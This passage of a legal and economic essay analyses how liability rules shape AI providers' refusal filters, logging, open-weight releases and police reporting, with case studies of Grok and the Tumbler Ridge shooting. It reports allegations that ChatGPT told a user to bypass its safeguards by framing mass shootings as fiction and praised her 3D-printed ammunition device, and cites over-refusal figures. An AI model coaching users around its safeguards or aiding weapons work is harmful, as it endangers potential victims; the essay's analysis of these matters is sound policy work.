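Kraakman wrote in a later survey, *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (1998), that gatekeeping against deliberate wrongdoing depends largely on how easily the wrongdoer can find someone else to help. A company planning a share offering, for example, needs an underwriter and has few to choose from. James Strahler, the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act, had more than 100 web-based models on his phone, so one provider's refusal might have delayed him by only a minute. Gatekeeping therefore works much better if most providers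 face similar rules. But even a weak gatekeeper can stop people who act on impulse, as many @Grok users apparently did.

Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, warns that gatekeepers may try harder to escape liability than to prevent wrongdoing, and that they depend financially on the clients they are supposed to watch. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech* suggests that AI companies might similarly respond to a negligence rule by adding more standard warnings instead of making their systems safer.

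### Two filters

An invented example shows how much the choice of rule can matter. A provider receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. Each malicious request that succeeds does $10,000 of harm. The provider can build no filter or one of these two:

- Filter A costs $1 million, stops 90% of malicious requests and wrongly refuses 1% of lawful ones.
- Filter B costs $1.5 million, stops 97% of malicious requests and wrongly refuses 10% of lawful ones.

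Each wrong refusal costs society $20. The provider bears $5 of this in lost business, and the disappointed user bears the rest.

Without a filter, the harm is $10 million. With Filter A, 100 malicious requests still succeed and do $1 million of harm. Filter A also refuses 9,990 lawful requests, which costs about $200,000. Its total cost, including the price of the filter, is about $2.2 million. Filter B reduces the harm to $300,000 but refuses 99,900 lawful requests, which costs about $2 million. Its total, including the price of the filter, is $3.8 million. Filter A is best for society because its total cost is lowest.

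The provider compares only the costs that it will bear itself. The table shows them in millions of dollars.

| Rule | No filter | Filter A | Filter B | Provider's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0 | 1.05 | 2.00 | No filter |
| Full liability for all harm | 10.00 | 2.05 | 2.30 | A |
| Negligence, with A as the standard of care | 10.00 | 1.05 | 2.00 | A |
| Liability for a 10% share | 1.00 | 1.15 | 2.03 | No filter |
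| Liability for a 20% share | 2.00 | 1.25 | 2.06 | A |
| $500,000 penalty for each success | 500.00 | 51.05 | 17.00 | B |

A provider that pays only a share of the harm builds A if its share is above about 12%. Below that, paying its share costs less than preventing the harm. A provider that owes full damages can also lack reason to build safeguards if few victims sue. If only one in ten sues successfully, the provider expects to pay $1,000 for each malicious request that succeeds, and it builds nothing.

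The penalty leads to B because each successful abuse now costs the provider 50 times the harm it does. The provider would switch from A to B at any penalty above roughly $13,600. It could also stop offering the feature, an option the table leaves out. If every lawful request is worth as much as a wrongly refused one, closing the feature would cost the provider about $5 million, compared with $17 million under B. Society would lose about $20 million of lawful use, twice the harm that abusers would have done with no filter. In this example, closure is the cheapest option for the provider at any penalty above about $100,000.

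A high penalty makes more sense if the authorities catch few violations. Kraakman describes a proposal to set corporate penalties at the social cost of the crime, adjusted for the chance of detection. By that reasoning, a $500,000 penalty would be about right for a $10,000 harm if the authorities caught one in 50 successful misuses. A provider that keeps good records and reports its users would then face a much higher expected penalty than one that does not.

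The example also illustrates Shavell's point about small companies. A provider with assets of $1.5 million would lose everything under full liability whether or not it built A, so it would have no financial reason to build A. Under a negligence rule, it could pay $1.05 million for A, including lost business, and keep $450,000.

Full liability does have one advantage over negligence, which is that it gives providers a reason to adopt better filters before courts expect them. Suppose researchers could develop a filter C that costs $1.5 million, stops 95% of malicious requests and wrongly refuses only 0.4% of lawful ones. Its total cost to society would be about $2.08 million, slightly less than A's. A provider with full liability would switch to C because it would save money by reducing the harm it has to pay for. Under negligence, a provider that only has to meet the standard of A would stay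 with A until courts began to expect C.

### Which law leads to which filter?

Most rules that could apply to a provider resemble one of these cases. The last column assumes a general image service that does not encourage misuse.

| Legal rule | Closest case | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|
| Section 230 immunity, or a shield against liability for users' acts | No liability | No filter |
| Helping a crime or copyright infringement, where the law requires intent | No liability | No filter |
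| German accessory liability | Negligence, because current safeguards make intent hard to prove | A |
| Negligence or design defect, with joint liability | Negligence | A |
| Negligence or design defect, with several liability | A share of the harm | A, unless the share is small |
| Article 5 of the EU AI Act | Negligence with a large fine | A if the standard is clear; otherwise perhaps B |
| Minnesota's HF 1606 | A penalty for each success | B, or closing the feature |

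Several liability could leave a provider with very little reason to act. If a jury found the provider 2% at fault, as one did with an Indiana motel owner over a guest's murder, the provider would expect to pay $200,000 without a filter and would not spend $1 million on A. In a negligence case, its share would have to exceed about 10.5%, rather than 12%, to make A worth building, because building A frees the provider from all liability. Nguyen and colleagues argue that joint and several liability would give companies of every size a stronger reason to invest in model safety. They accept that it could slow innovation by smaller developers but think the benefits justify this.

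The EU's ban is harder to classify because a provider cannot be sure which safeguards a regulator will consider adequate. Choosing B costs the provider about $950,000 more than choosing A. If B were certain to satisfy the regulator, even a 3% chance of a €35 million fine for choosing A would make B worthwhile. Clear guidance on what counts as adequate could therefore prevent many wrong refusals.

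Minnesota's law lets a court award victims three times their actual losses, or $30,000 a picture in the example. The law would be close to full liability if victims could recover only their actual losses, but tripling them is enough to make B cheaper than A. The civil penalty can be much larger. According to TechSpot, xAI calculated that a company whose users made 100,000 unlawful images could owe up to $50 billion. No court has imposed that maximum, but a cautious company may still plan for it.

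*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes protecting developers from tort claims over users' misuse if they join a private system of oversight. Developers would remain liable under statutes and for harm from their own use of the model. They would build refusal and friction if the private body required it for protection, but would have little reason to if the body asked only for a published safety policy. A weaker version of the proposal would presume that a participating developer was not liable but let the victim prove otherwise, which would keep some pressure on developers to prevent misuse when oversight was poor.

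### Wrongful refusals

People can rarely sue when a chatbot refuses a lawful request, so liability only pushes providers to refuse more. They hold back mainly because refusals lose them business. In the example, a provider with full liability chooses A only because each wrong refusal costs it $5. If it lost less than about $2.20 on each one, it would choose B, although A would still be better for society. Under a negligence rule with A as the standard, it would choose A even if wrong refusals cost it nothing.

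How strict a filter should be also depends on what it blocks. B becomes the better filter when a wrong refusal costs society less than about $2.20. Wrong refusals probably cost less than that for CSAM, since almost nobody has a lawful reason to ask for anything close to it. *Disinformation, Stochastic Harm, and Costly Effort* (2021), which models social media regulation, supports a similar distinction. In its model, strict liability suits unambiguously harmful material such as CSAM, partly because the regulator does not have to monitor the platform's effort. It works less well for disinformation, where the link between a post and later harm is loose. Bikini pictures are among the harder cases for a filter, because swimwear shops and holidaymakers have ordinary reasons to make them.

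Researchers have measured wrongful refusals mostly in text models. A 2023 test called XSTest used 250 harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). One version of Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them, much more than it would in ordinary use, because the questions were designed to be confusing. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that new filters had cut the success rate of attempts to extract forbidden information, mainly about chemical weapons, from 86% to 4.4%, while increasing refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. This suggests that a provider can sometimes greatly reduce misuse with few additional wrong refusals, at least on a narrow subject.

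Comparable figures for Grok's pictures would help courts a great deal, but xAI has offered only examples of the lawful images that Minnesota's law would block. One, described by TechSpot, is a picture that turns two politicians, J.B. Pritzker of Illinois and Chris Christie of New Jersey, into sumo wrestlers. A provider afraid of a $500,000 penalty might well refuse to make it, but the example doesn't show how often the law would block lawful images.

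### What xAI changed, and why

In January 2026 xAI added friction by limiting @Grok's image generation to subscribers, and refusal by adding blocks on sexualised edits of real people. The changes came within a week of each other, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the drop in revealing pictures that followed. Spier's assumption about harmful users suggests that the fee contributed less to the drop than the billing details subscribers had to provide.

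It is also hard to say which pressure led to the changes. Before the paywall, India's government had ordered X to remove such material, and the pictures were causing outrage in many countries. On 9 January, the day after the paywall, three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. Indonesia and Malaysia then cut off access to Grok, and on 12 January the British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X. The senators' letter came too late to explain the paywall, but any of these events could have contributed to X's later blocks.

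An app store can put pressure on a provider faster than a court can, because it can withhold distribution without proving fault or waiting for a trial. This power makes it a gatekeeper in Kraakman's sense. But an app store also earns money from popular apps, and nobody holds its owner accountable if it removes an app unfairly or leaves a harmful one in place.

The regional limits are better evidence that law mattered. X said in January that it would block pictures of real people in bikinis and similar clothing where such pictures were illegal. The plaintiffs in *Doe v. X.AI* allege that restrictions applied in the United Kingdom but did not stop such pictures in the United States. Public anger and the threat of removal from app stores gave xAI reason to change Grok everywhere, so they do not easily explain why the limits differed between countries.

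Minnesota provides a clearer comparison because only one state's law changed. *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that xAI said it had disabled nudification for users in the state and placed special restrictions on Grok Imagine there. xAI also said its moderation of image-editing prompts from Minnesota had increased by more than 10%. The company faced possible penalties of $500,000 a picture and made these changes without waiting for a ruling on whether the law was constitutional. They were in place by the time Judge Frank refused its request for an injunction on 4 September.

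xAI's own rules already banned nudifying real people before it made these changes, so its safeguards must have allowed some pictures that it later blocked in Minnesota. Some may have been unlawful, and others harmless edits that xAI blocked out of caution. The 10% figure does not separate the two, and it comes from xAI, which had a reason to show the court that the law was disrupting its business. Comparing Grok in Minnesota before and after 2 October, when the appeals court suspended the law, would help show how much of the change depended on the threat of penalties.

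### Liability along the supply chain

Many deployers use a model that another company developed, and the deployer and developer may each leave safety to the other. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that supplies several competing businesses. The businesses bear the cost of accidents, such as bad advice from a travel agency's chatbot, but the developer and the businesses can all pay for extra safety training.

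In the economic model, a business's cost per unit sold is *a* + *b*/*n*<sup>β</sup>. The second term is the accident cost, where *n* is the effective amount of safety data and β measures how easily the AI model learns from it. If β is one half, a business needs four times as much data to halve the accident cost. The business's own data is more effective because it is closer to the task, but the developer's data improves the AI model for every customer.

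Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The developer may invest too little, because its fees do not capture the full value its work creates for the businesses. Making the developer liable for accidents produces similar results, since it can pass the cost on in its fees. A legal minimum for safety does increase investment, but a strict one reduces profits and could drive the developer out of the market.

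These results apply best to mistakes that embarrass a business in front of its customers. The victim of a deepfake is usually a stranger to the deployer, which may lose nothing from the harm unless the law makes it pay. Tsoy also assumes that more safety training never makes a generative model less useful, so the analysis cannot show whether a rule would lead to too many refusals of legitimate requests.

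### Open-weight release

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, users can train the refusals out. A website can add friction before the download by requiring a name or a licence agreement, but it cannot control the copies people make afterwards. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes such releases as irreversible, which makes precautions before release more important.

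Liability could push developers towards either hosting a model or publishing it. Rules that base liability on what the developer knows or controls tend to favour publishing, because the developer then never sees the prompts. The exemption for non-commercial open-source software in the EU's new product liability rules also favours publishing. A company could therefore reduce its legal risk by publishing a model instead of hosting it, even though hosting would let it stop more abuse.

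Rules that make developers liable for foreseeable misuse give them reason to build refusal and friction. Under such rules, a developer that releases a model can still be liable for misuse of copies it can no longer change, which is partly why Mojica-Hanke and colleagues recommend hosting models rather than releasing them. The suit against Stability AI may also make other developers more cautious, whatever its result.

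Under full liability, hosting the model with filter A costs the developer about $2.05 million. If the developer could escape all liability by releasing the model instead, it would do so if it expected to lose less than $2.05 million in hosting revenue. Harm would then rise from $1 million to $10 million, assuming abusers removed every safeguard. If the developer remained fully liable after release, it would release the model only if doing so were worth nearly $8 million more to it than hosting.

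Holding developers fully liable after release could also prevent releases that do more good than harm. Other people can adapt an open-weight model, study it and run it without sending private data to a company. The developer gives away most of these benefits, so it may not release a valuable model if it has to pay for all the harm.

The extra harm from a release also depends on what abusers could already use. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models this as the delay that withholding a model causes for each kind of user, accounting for whether wrongdoers can switch to something else. If a similar model is already available, withholding another one delays abusers very little while still inconveniencing everyone else. Close substitutes already exist in some fields. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, OpenAI found in August 2025 that its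 open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Leading Chinese open-weight models did about as well.

There is little direct evidence of how liability affects decisions to release models. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) examines how developers respond to regulation of openness, but it does not model liability. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that since 2023 the number of open-weight models, and of developers releasing them, has grown faster than for closed models. Liability has not stopped these releases so far, but courts have hardly begun to rule on claims against open-weight developers, so many of these developers may not yet see it as a serious risk.

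A negligence rule could avoid some of the difficulty by judging developers on what they could reasonably have done before release. For example, they could have removed sexual images of children from the training data, which takes almost nothing away from lawful users. The same rule could apply to a company that later builds an app on the model, since that company does see its users' prompts and can refuse them.

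## Does keeping logs raise or lower a provider's liability?

A provider's logs can be evidence for or against it. Suppose a man denies making a fake nude of a colleague. The logs can show which account sent the request and when. They can also show that the provider refused him forty times, or that it kept serving him for a month after the colleague complained.

The effect of more logging on a provider's liability depends partly on whether the legal rule considers what the provider knew, what it wanted or how careful it was, and partly on whether anyone reads the logs. A company that stores a billion conversations unread has a great deal of evidence but knows little about what it contains. The company usually gains that knowledge when an employee opens a conversation, and courts have not settled whether an automated flag also counts as knowledge.

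### Rules that depend on knowledge

Under section 876(b) of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a provider that knows about a user's wrong and keeps helping the user can owe damages to the victim. Apart from complaints, the provider is most likely to learn of the wrong by reading its logs. Reviewing logs therefore raises its risk of liability only if it then lets the user continue, because closing the account ends the help. German criminal law is similar on stored CSAM. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found that a provider is not liable for storing it until the provider knows what it holds.

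American law (18 U.S.C. § 2258A) also requires an online service that learns of facts pointing to an apparent offence involving child sexual abuse material to report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to the police. A service with at least 100 million monthly users that knowingly and wilfully fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000 the first time and up to $1 million after that.

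However, companies do not have to monitor their users or search for CSAM. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. If a statute forced a company to search, a defendant could argue that the company had acted as the government's agent and ask the judge to exclude the evidence. Because each discovery creates a new duty to report, a company that searches takes on obligations it would avoid by never looking.

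xAI looks, and uses its reports as evidence of good faith. In its complaint against Terry Harwood, quoted by Techdirt, the company says that in 2026 it suspended 52,222 accounts and sent NCMEC 73,604 reports, which led to at least 244 arrests. It filed the complaint in mid-July, so the figures cover little more than half a year. They work out at about one arrest for every 300 reports. That does not mean most of the reports were mistaken, because several can concern one person, many users live abroad and investigations take months.

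The number of reports is also a poor measure of their quality. The plaintiff who alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make thousands of abusive images of her also faults xAI's report to NCMEC. According to an account quoted by Techdirt, the report, sent in February, contained only the original photograph. xAI allegedly did not respond when police asked for the generated images and for IP address information that would have helped identify him. Section 2258A leaves the contents of a report largely to the company's discretion, so xAI may have complied with the statute even if these allegations are true. But they would hurt xAI in a negligence case, because they suggest that it had the evidence and withheld it from NCMEC and the police.

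Opponents can use a company's reports against it too, as Minnesota did with xAI's in defending its nudification ban.

### Choosing not to know

If knowing about misuse can increase a provider's liability, the provider may be tempted to avoid finding out. The main legal limit on this is the doctrine of wilful blindness, under which courts generally treat deliberate ignorance as equivalent to knowledge. The Supreme Court set out the test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). Pentalpha had copied a deep fryer made by SEB, a French competitor. It bought its sample in Hong Kong, where the fryer carried no American patent markings, and then hired a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning that it had copied SEB's design.

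The Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Carelessness and recklessness are not enough. A provider that deletes chats after 30 days because its users want privacy would not normally be wilfully blind. A provider that switched off its scans to avoid finding more CSAM probably would be, although it could point out that § 2258A expressly does not require it to search.

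A provider may still be liable if it designs its service so that it cannot see what users do. In *In re Aimster* (2003), a file-sharing service encrypted its users' traffic and said that it could not know what they were copying. A federal appeals court treated this as wilful blindness. The company had also taught its users how to share copyrighted music, so the case does not show that a chatbot provider is wilfully blind just because it encrypts chats.

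The suspicion must also be reasonably specific. Nearly every large provider believes that somebody is misusing its model. In *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010), another appeals court held that eBay was not liable for trademark infringement merely because it knew in general that some sellers offered counterfeits. The court added that a company with reason to suspect particular sales may not deliberately avoid learning about them.

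### Purpose, care and missing evidence

Some rules make a provider liable only if it wanted the wrong to happen, including the Model Penal Code's rule on accomplices and the copyright rule in *Cox v. Sony*. Logs of what users did are weak evidence of that. The company's own analysis of the logs could hurt it more, such as a report that undressing requests bring in a third of new subscribers, followed by a campaign to attract more. Records of refusals and bans help a company that tries to stop misuse because they are evidence of the opposite purpose, and even Cox's weak record of warnings helped it.

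In a negligence or design defect case, ignorance of misuse is a poor defence, since the victim can argue that a reasonable company would have looked for it. Logs also let a provider measure how often its filter fails and fix it. Under Article 5 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a general model is expected to correct misuse that it observes, which is hard to do without records. But logs can increase liability if they show that the same trick worked for months and the provider changed nothing.

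Courts can also draw conclusions from missing records. Under the EU's new product liability rules, they presume a product was defective if the company fails to disclose evidence as ordered. In American federal courts, under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a company may delete logs routinely until it should expect a lawsuit, and must then take reasonable steps to keep the relevant ones. If it loses those logs and intended to deprive the other side of them, the judge can tell the jury to presume they were unfavourable to the company.

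| Rule | What matters | Effect of more logging |
|---|---|---|
| Aiding a civil wrong, section 876(b) | Whether the provider knew of the wrong and helped | Raises exposure if staff read the logs and leave the user active |
| Reporting CSAM, § 2258A | Whether the provider knew and wilfully stayed silent | Raises it, because each discovery brings a duty to report |
| Accomplice liability under the Model Penal Code; copyright after *Cox* | What the provider wanted, or for copyright whether it tailored the service to infringement | Little effect; records of enforcement help |
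| German accessory liability | Whether the individual responsible foresaw the crime and accepted it | Raises it for crimes found and ignored; records of working safeguards help |
| Negligence and design defect | Whether the provider or its design was reasonable | Lowers it if the provider acts on what it finds, and raises it if not |
| Minnesota's HF 1606 | Whether the tool nudified someone | Raises it, because the state can count each picture |
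| EU presumption of a defect; Rule 37(e) | Whether the company withheld or destroyed evidence | Lowers it if the company keeps and produces the logs |

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

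An automated system at OpenAI had detected her ChatGPT account eight months earlier, in June 2025, and passed it to human reviewers, according to a letter to Canada's AI minister from the company's vice president of global policy (O'Leary, 2026). The reviewers considered whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. Her messages described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed them, and some wanted to contact the police, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting cited by the law firm Edelson in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*.

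OpenAI banned the account but did not call the police. Its threshold for doing so was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, 1News (2026) reported, and the company says it saw no credible and imminent planning. British Columbia alleges that OpenAI staff recommended notifying the police and that its leaders rejected the advice, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public.

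The company has since loosened its criteria and no longer expects a user to mention a target, a means and a time before it considers a referral. Mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. O'Leary also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. She wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI "would refer the account banned in June 2025" if it discovered the account today.

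The date these criteria changed matters because American evidence rules generally stop plaintiffs from using improvements made after an injury to prove negligence, but don't cover improvements made before it. O'Leary dated some of the work to "several months" before her letter of 26 February, and the company did not answer when Global News asked for exact dates. If the new criteria were in force before the shooting, the plaintiffs could ask why nobody applied them to accounts that OpenAI had recently banned.

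Victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting and their families have filed dozens of suits against OpenAI in a California federal court, accusing it of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants these cases tried in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that British Columbia announced its own suit on 21 September and said that OpenAI had refused to give it the conversations.

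The court has not yet decided whether OpenAI owed the victims anything, but on 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled that most of the quoted conversations must become public. *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that she allowed only narrow redactions, such as advice on making weapons. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of electronic messages, applies to ChatGPT. The Act covers two categories of service, and Congress used the same two to define who must report CSAM under § 2258A. Her finding therefore leaves some doubt about whether a company that offers only a chatbot must report CSAM, though OpenAI does so anyway.

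Both sides now rely on the logs. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. *Mother Jones* reported that the chatbot also advised her to get round its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction, and called an ammunition device she had 3D-printed "super cute". OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. The refusals are good evidence that its safeguards often worked, but the plaintiffs can argue that each one was also a warning to the company.

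OpenAI's defence in the Florida State University suit is that it could not have known what the gunman planned. That defence is harder to use for Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI's monitoring worked better. A company comparing the two cases might conclude that it should review fewer accounts.

### Does a provider have a duty to warn?

American law does not usually require anyone to protect a stranger from somebody else's crime. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman easily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist had the campus police detain him, but they soon let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and Poddar killed her.

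California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or by professional standards should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The duty arises from the special relationship between therapist and patient. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the same court found no duty to warn when a young offender threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood. A later California statute limits therapists' liability to cases where a patient told them of a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

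OpenAI argues that it has no such duty, and it is right that a chatbot company differs from a therapist in important ways. A therapist examines one patient at a time and is trained to judge danger, while a company's reviewer reads text that may be fiction, written by someone they have never met. Public accounts of Van Rootselaar's flagged messages describe scenarios of gun violence but don't mention a threat to a named person, so even a therapist might have had no duty to warn under the California rules.

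Some users confide in chatbots as they would in a therapist, though, and the provider can read what they write and block their accounts. California's courts have also extended special relationships beyond therapy. In 2018 the state's Supreme Court held that universities must take reasonable care to protect students from foreseeable violence in class. But the university had that relationship with the victim, its student, whereas OpenAI had no connection with most of the people in Tumbler Ridge.

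Earlier internet cases offer some support for both answers. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), the owner of a networking site for models allegedly knew that two men were using it to find women to rape. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not block a claim for failing to warn users, but it did not decide whether the owner had a duty to warn them. In *Dyroff*, the same court found that a website had no duty to protect a user from a drug dealer he met there.

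The plaintiffs may do better by relying on what ChatGPT wrote. A person who makes a danger worse owes ordinary care even without a special relationship, so the advice on improving an ammunition device could matter more than OpenAI's failure to warn the police. The plaintiffs would still have to prove that the advice contributed to the deaths. To win on the failure to warn, they would have to show that a call to the police in June would probably have prevented an attack the following February.

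The effect of a duty to warn on logging would depend on how a court defined the duty. If it covered only dangers that a provider recognised, the provider could avoid it by not reviewing conversations, but if it also covered dangers that a provider should have recognised, every provider would have reason to read far more of what its users write.

### The cost to other users

Logs kept to catch abusers also contain everyone else's conversations, and parties in unrelated lawsuits can request them. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to give news publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The publishers, who are suing over copyright, wanted to see how often the chatbot reproduces their articles in ordinary use. OpenAI objected that 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case, and offered to search the sample and produce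 only the relevant ones.

Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. He reasoned that users had sent their messages to OpenAI voluntarily and that the safeguards adequately protected their privacy. Removing names helps, but details of a divorce or an illness can still identify a person. For several months in 2025, an earlier order had also made OpenAI keep many chats that users had deleted.

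Mistaken reports to the police are another drawback. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 100 million users are planning an attack. A detector finds 90 of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users, or about 100,000 people. Even if reviewers then clear 99% of the harmless users and keep all 90 attackers, they will report about 1,000 innocent people to the police along with the 90 attackers. These numbers are invented, but any search for something very rare has this problem.

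A mistaken report can do lasting damage. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his small son's infected groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures as CSAM, and the company reported him. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account, as the *New York Times* reported the following year.

People may also stop asking lawful questions if they think someone is watching. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, found in a 2016 study that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the 2013 revelations about American surveillance. That study concerned surveillance by a government, and people may worry less about a company. But someone with violent thoughts who wants help has particular reason to fear being reported.

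Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argues that low reporting thresholds would encourage companies to watch their users more closely and expose innocent people to police investigations. He would require companies to publish their standards for referring users to the police and the number of reports they make each year. Giansante, in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap*, wants a legal duty to report, noting that banks must flag suspicious transactions and that health professionals have reporting duties too. Banks, however, file huge numbers of reports about customers who have done nothing wrong, which makes her comparison less reassuring. Publishing a bad standard would not help much either, so Geist's proposal probably needs a regulator who can change the standard.

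### A safe harbour for monitoring

The law has penalised monitoring before. In 1991 the online service CompuServe won a libel case because it had not reviewed what its users could read. Four years later, a New York court treated a competitor, Prodigy, as the publisher of a user's post, largely because Prodigy screened its message boards. Congress passed Section 230 the next year, partly to reverse that result. The statute protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith, but it is doubtful how far it helps a provider whose own model wrote the material.

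Congress could give providers similar protection, usually called a safe harbour, for reviewing logs. A narrow version already exists for CSAM. A companion statute, § 2258B, blocks most claims over a company's reports to NCMEC unless the company acted recklessly or with malice. Extending that protection to reports about violence would address providers' fear of being sued by wrongly accused users.

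If the law protected providers from liability for reporting a user but not for staying silent, they would report too many users. Suppose a provider sees one chance in 10,000 that a flagged user will kill someone, and expects to pay $50 million if he does and it hasn't reported him. Staying silent then costs the provider $5,000 on average, while a protected report takes a few minutes of an employee's time, so it would report almost every flagged user.

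A better safe harbour would also protect a reasonable decision not to report. Reviewing an account would not by itself create a duty, and the provider would keep its protection if it followed a published standard and acted promptly on what it found. It would lose that protection if it ignored a known abuser. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, the court would then ask whether OpenAI's reporting threshold was reasonable and whether its reviewers applied it properly, and OpenAI could still lose. Because the purpose is to encourage review, the protection should not cover what the model told the user.

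Canada is considering something similar. Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, was still before a parliamentary committee in early December, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Chatbot services would have to take emergency measures in a crisis, according to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*. GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, says a new regulator could issue guidance on when to contact the police, and companies could defend themselves by proving due diligence. The bill's text, published by the Parliament of Canada, would also require social media services to tell the regulator what criteria they use for notifying the police and how often they do so.

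Critics of the bill object to a clause that would make chatbots interrupt users who express an intention to kill or seriously injure someone. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that providers would have to scrutinise vast numbers of lawful conversations to find the few that qualify. That is true if scrutiny means automated scanning, which large providers already do. But a model can interrupt a conversation without the provider storing it or showing it to an employee, so the clause need not create many new logs.

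Stricter monitoring may also lead some users to leave. According to OpenAI, after a series of cautious answers in autumn 2025, Van Rootselaar wrote that she disliked the newer versions of ChatGPT and would use another AI model. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. If she did switch, OpenAI's logs would contain little of what she asked in the last months before the shooting, and if she had chosen a model that runs on her own computer, no provider would have had any record of it.
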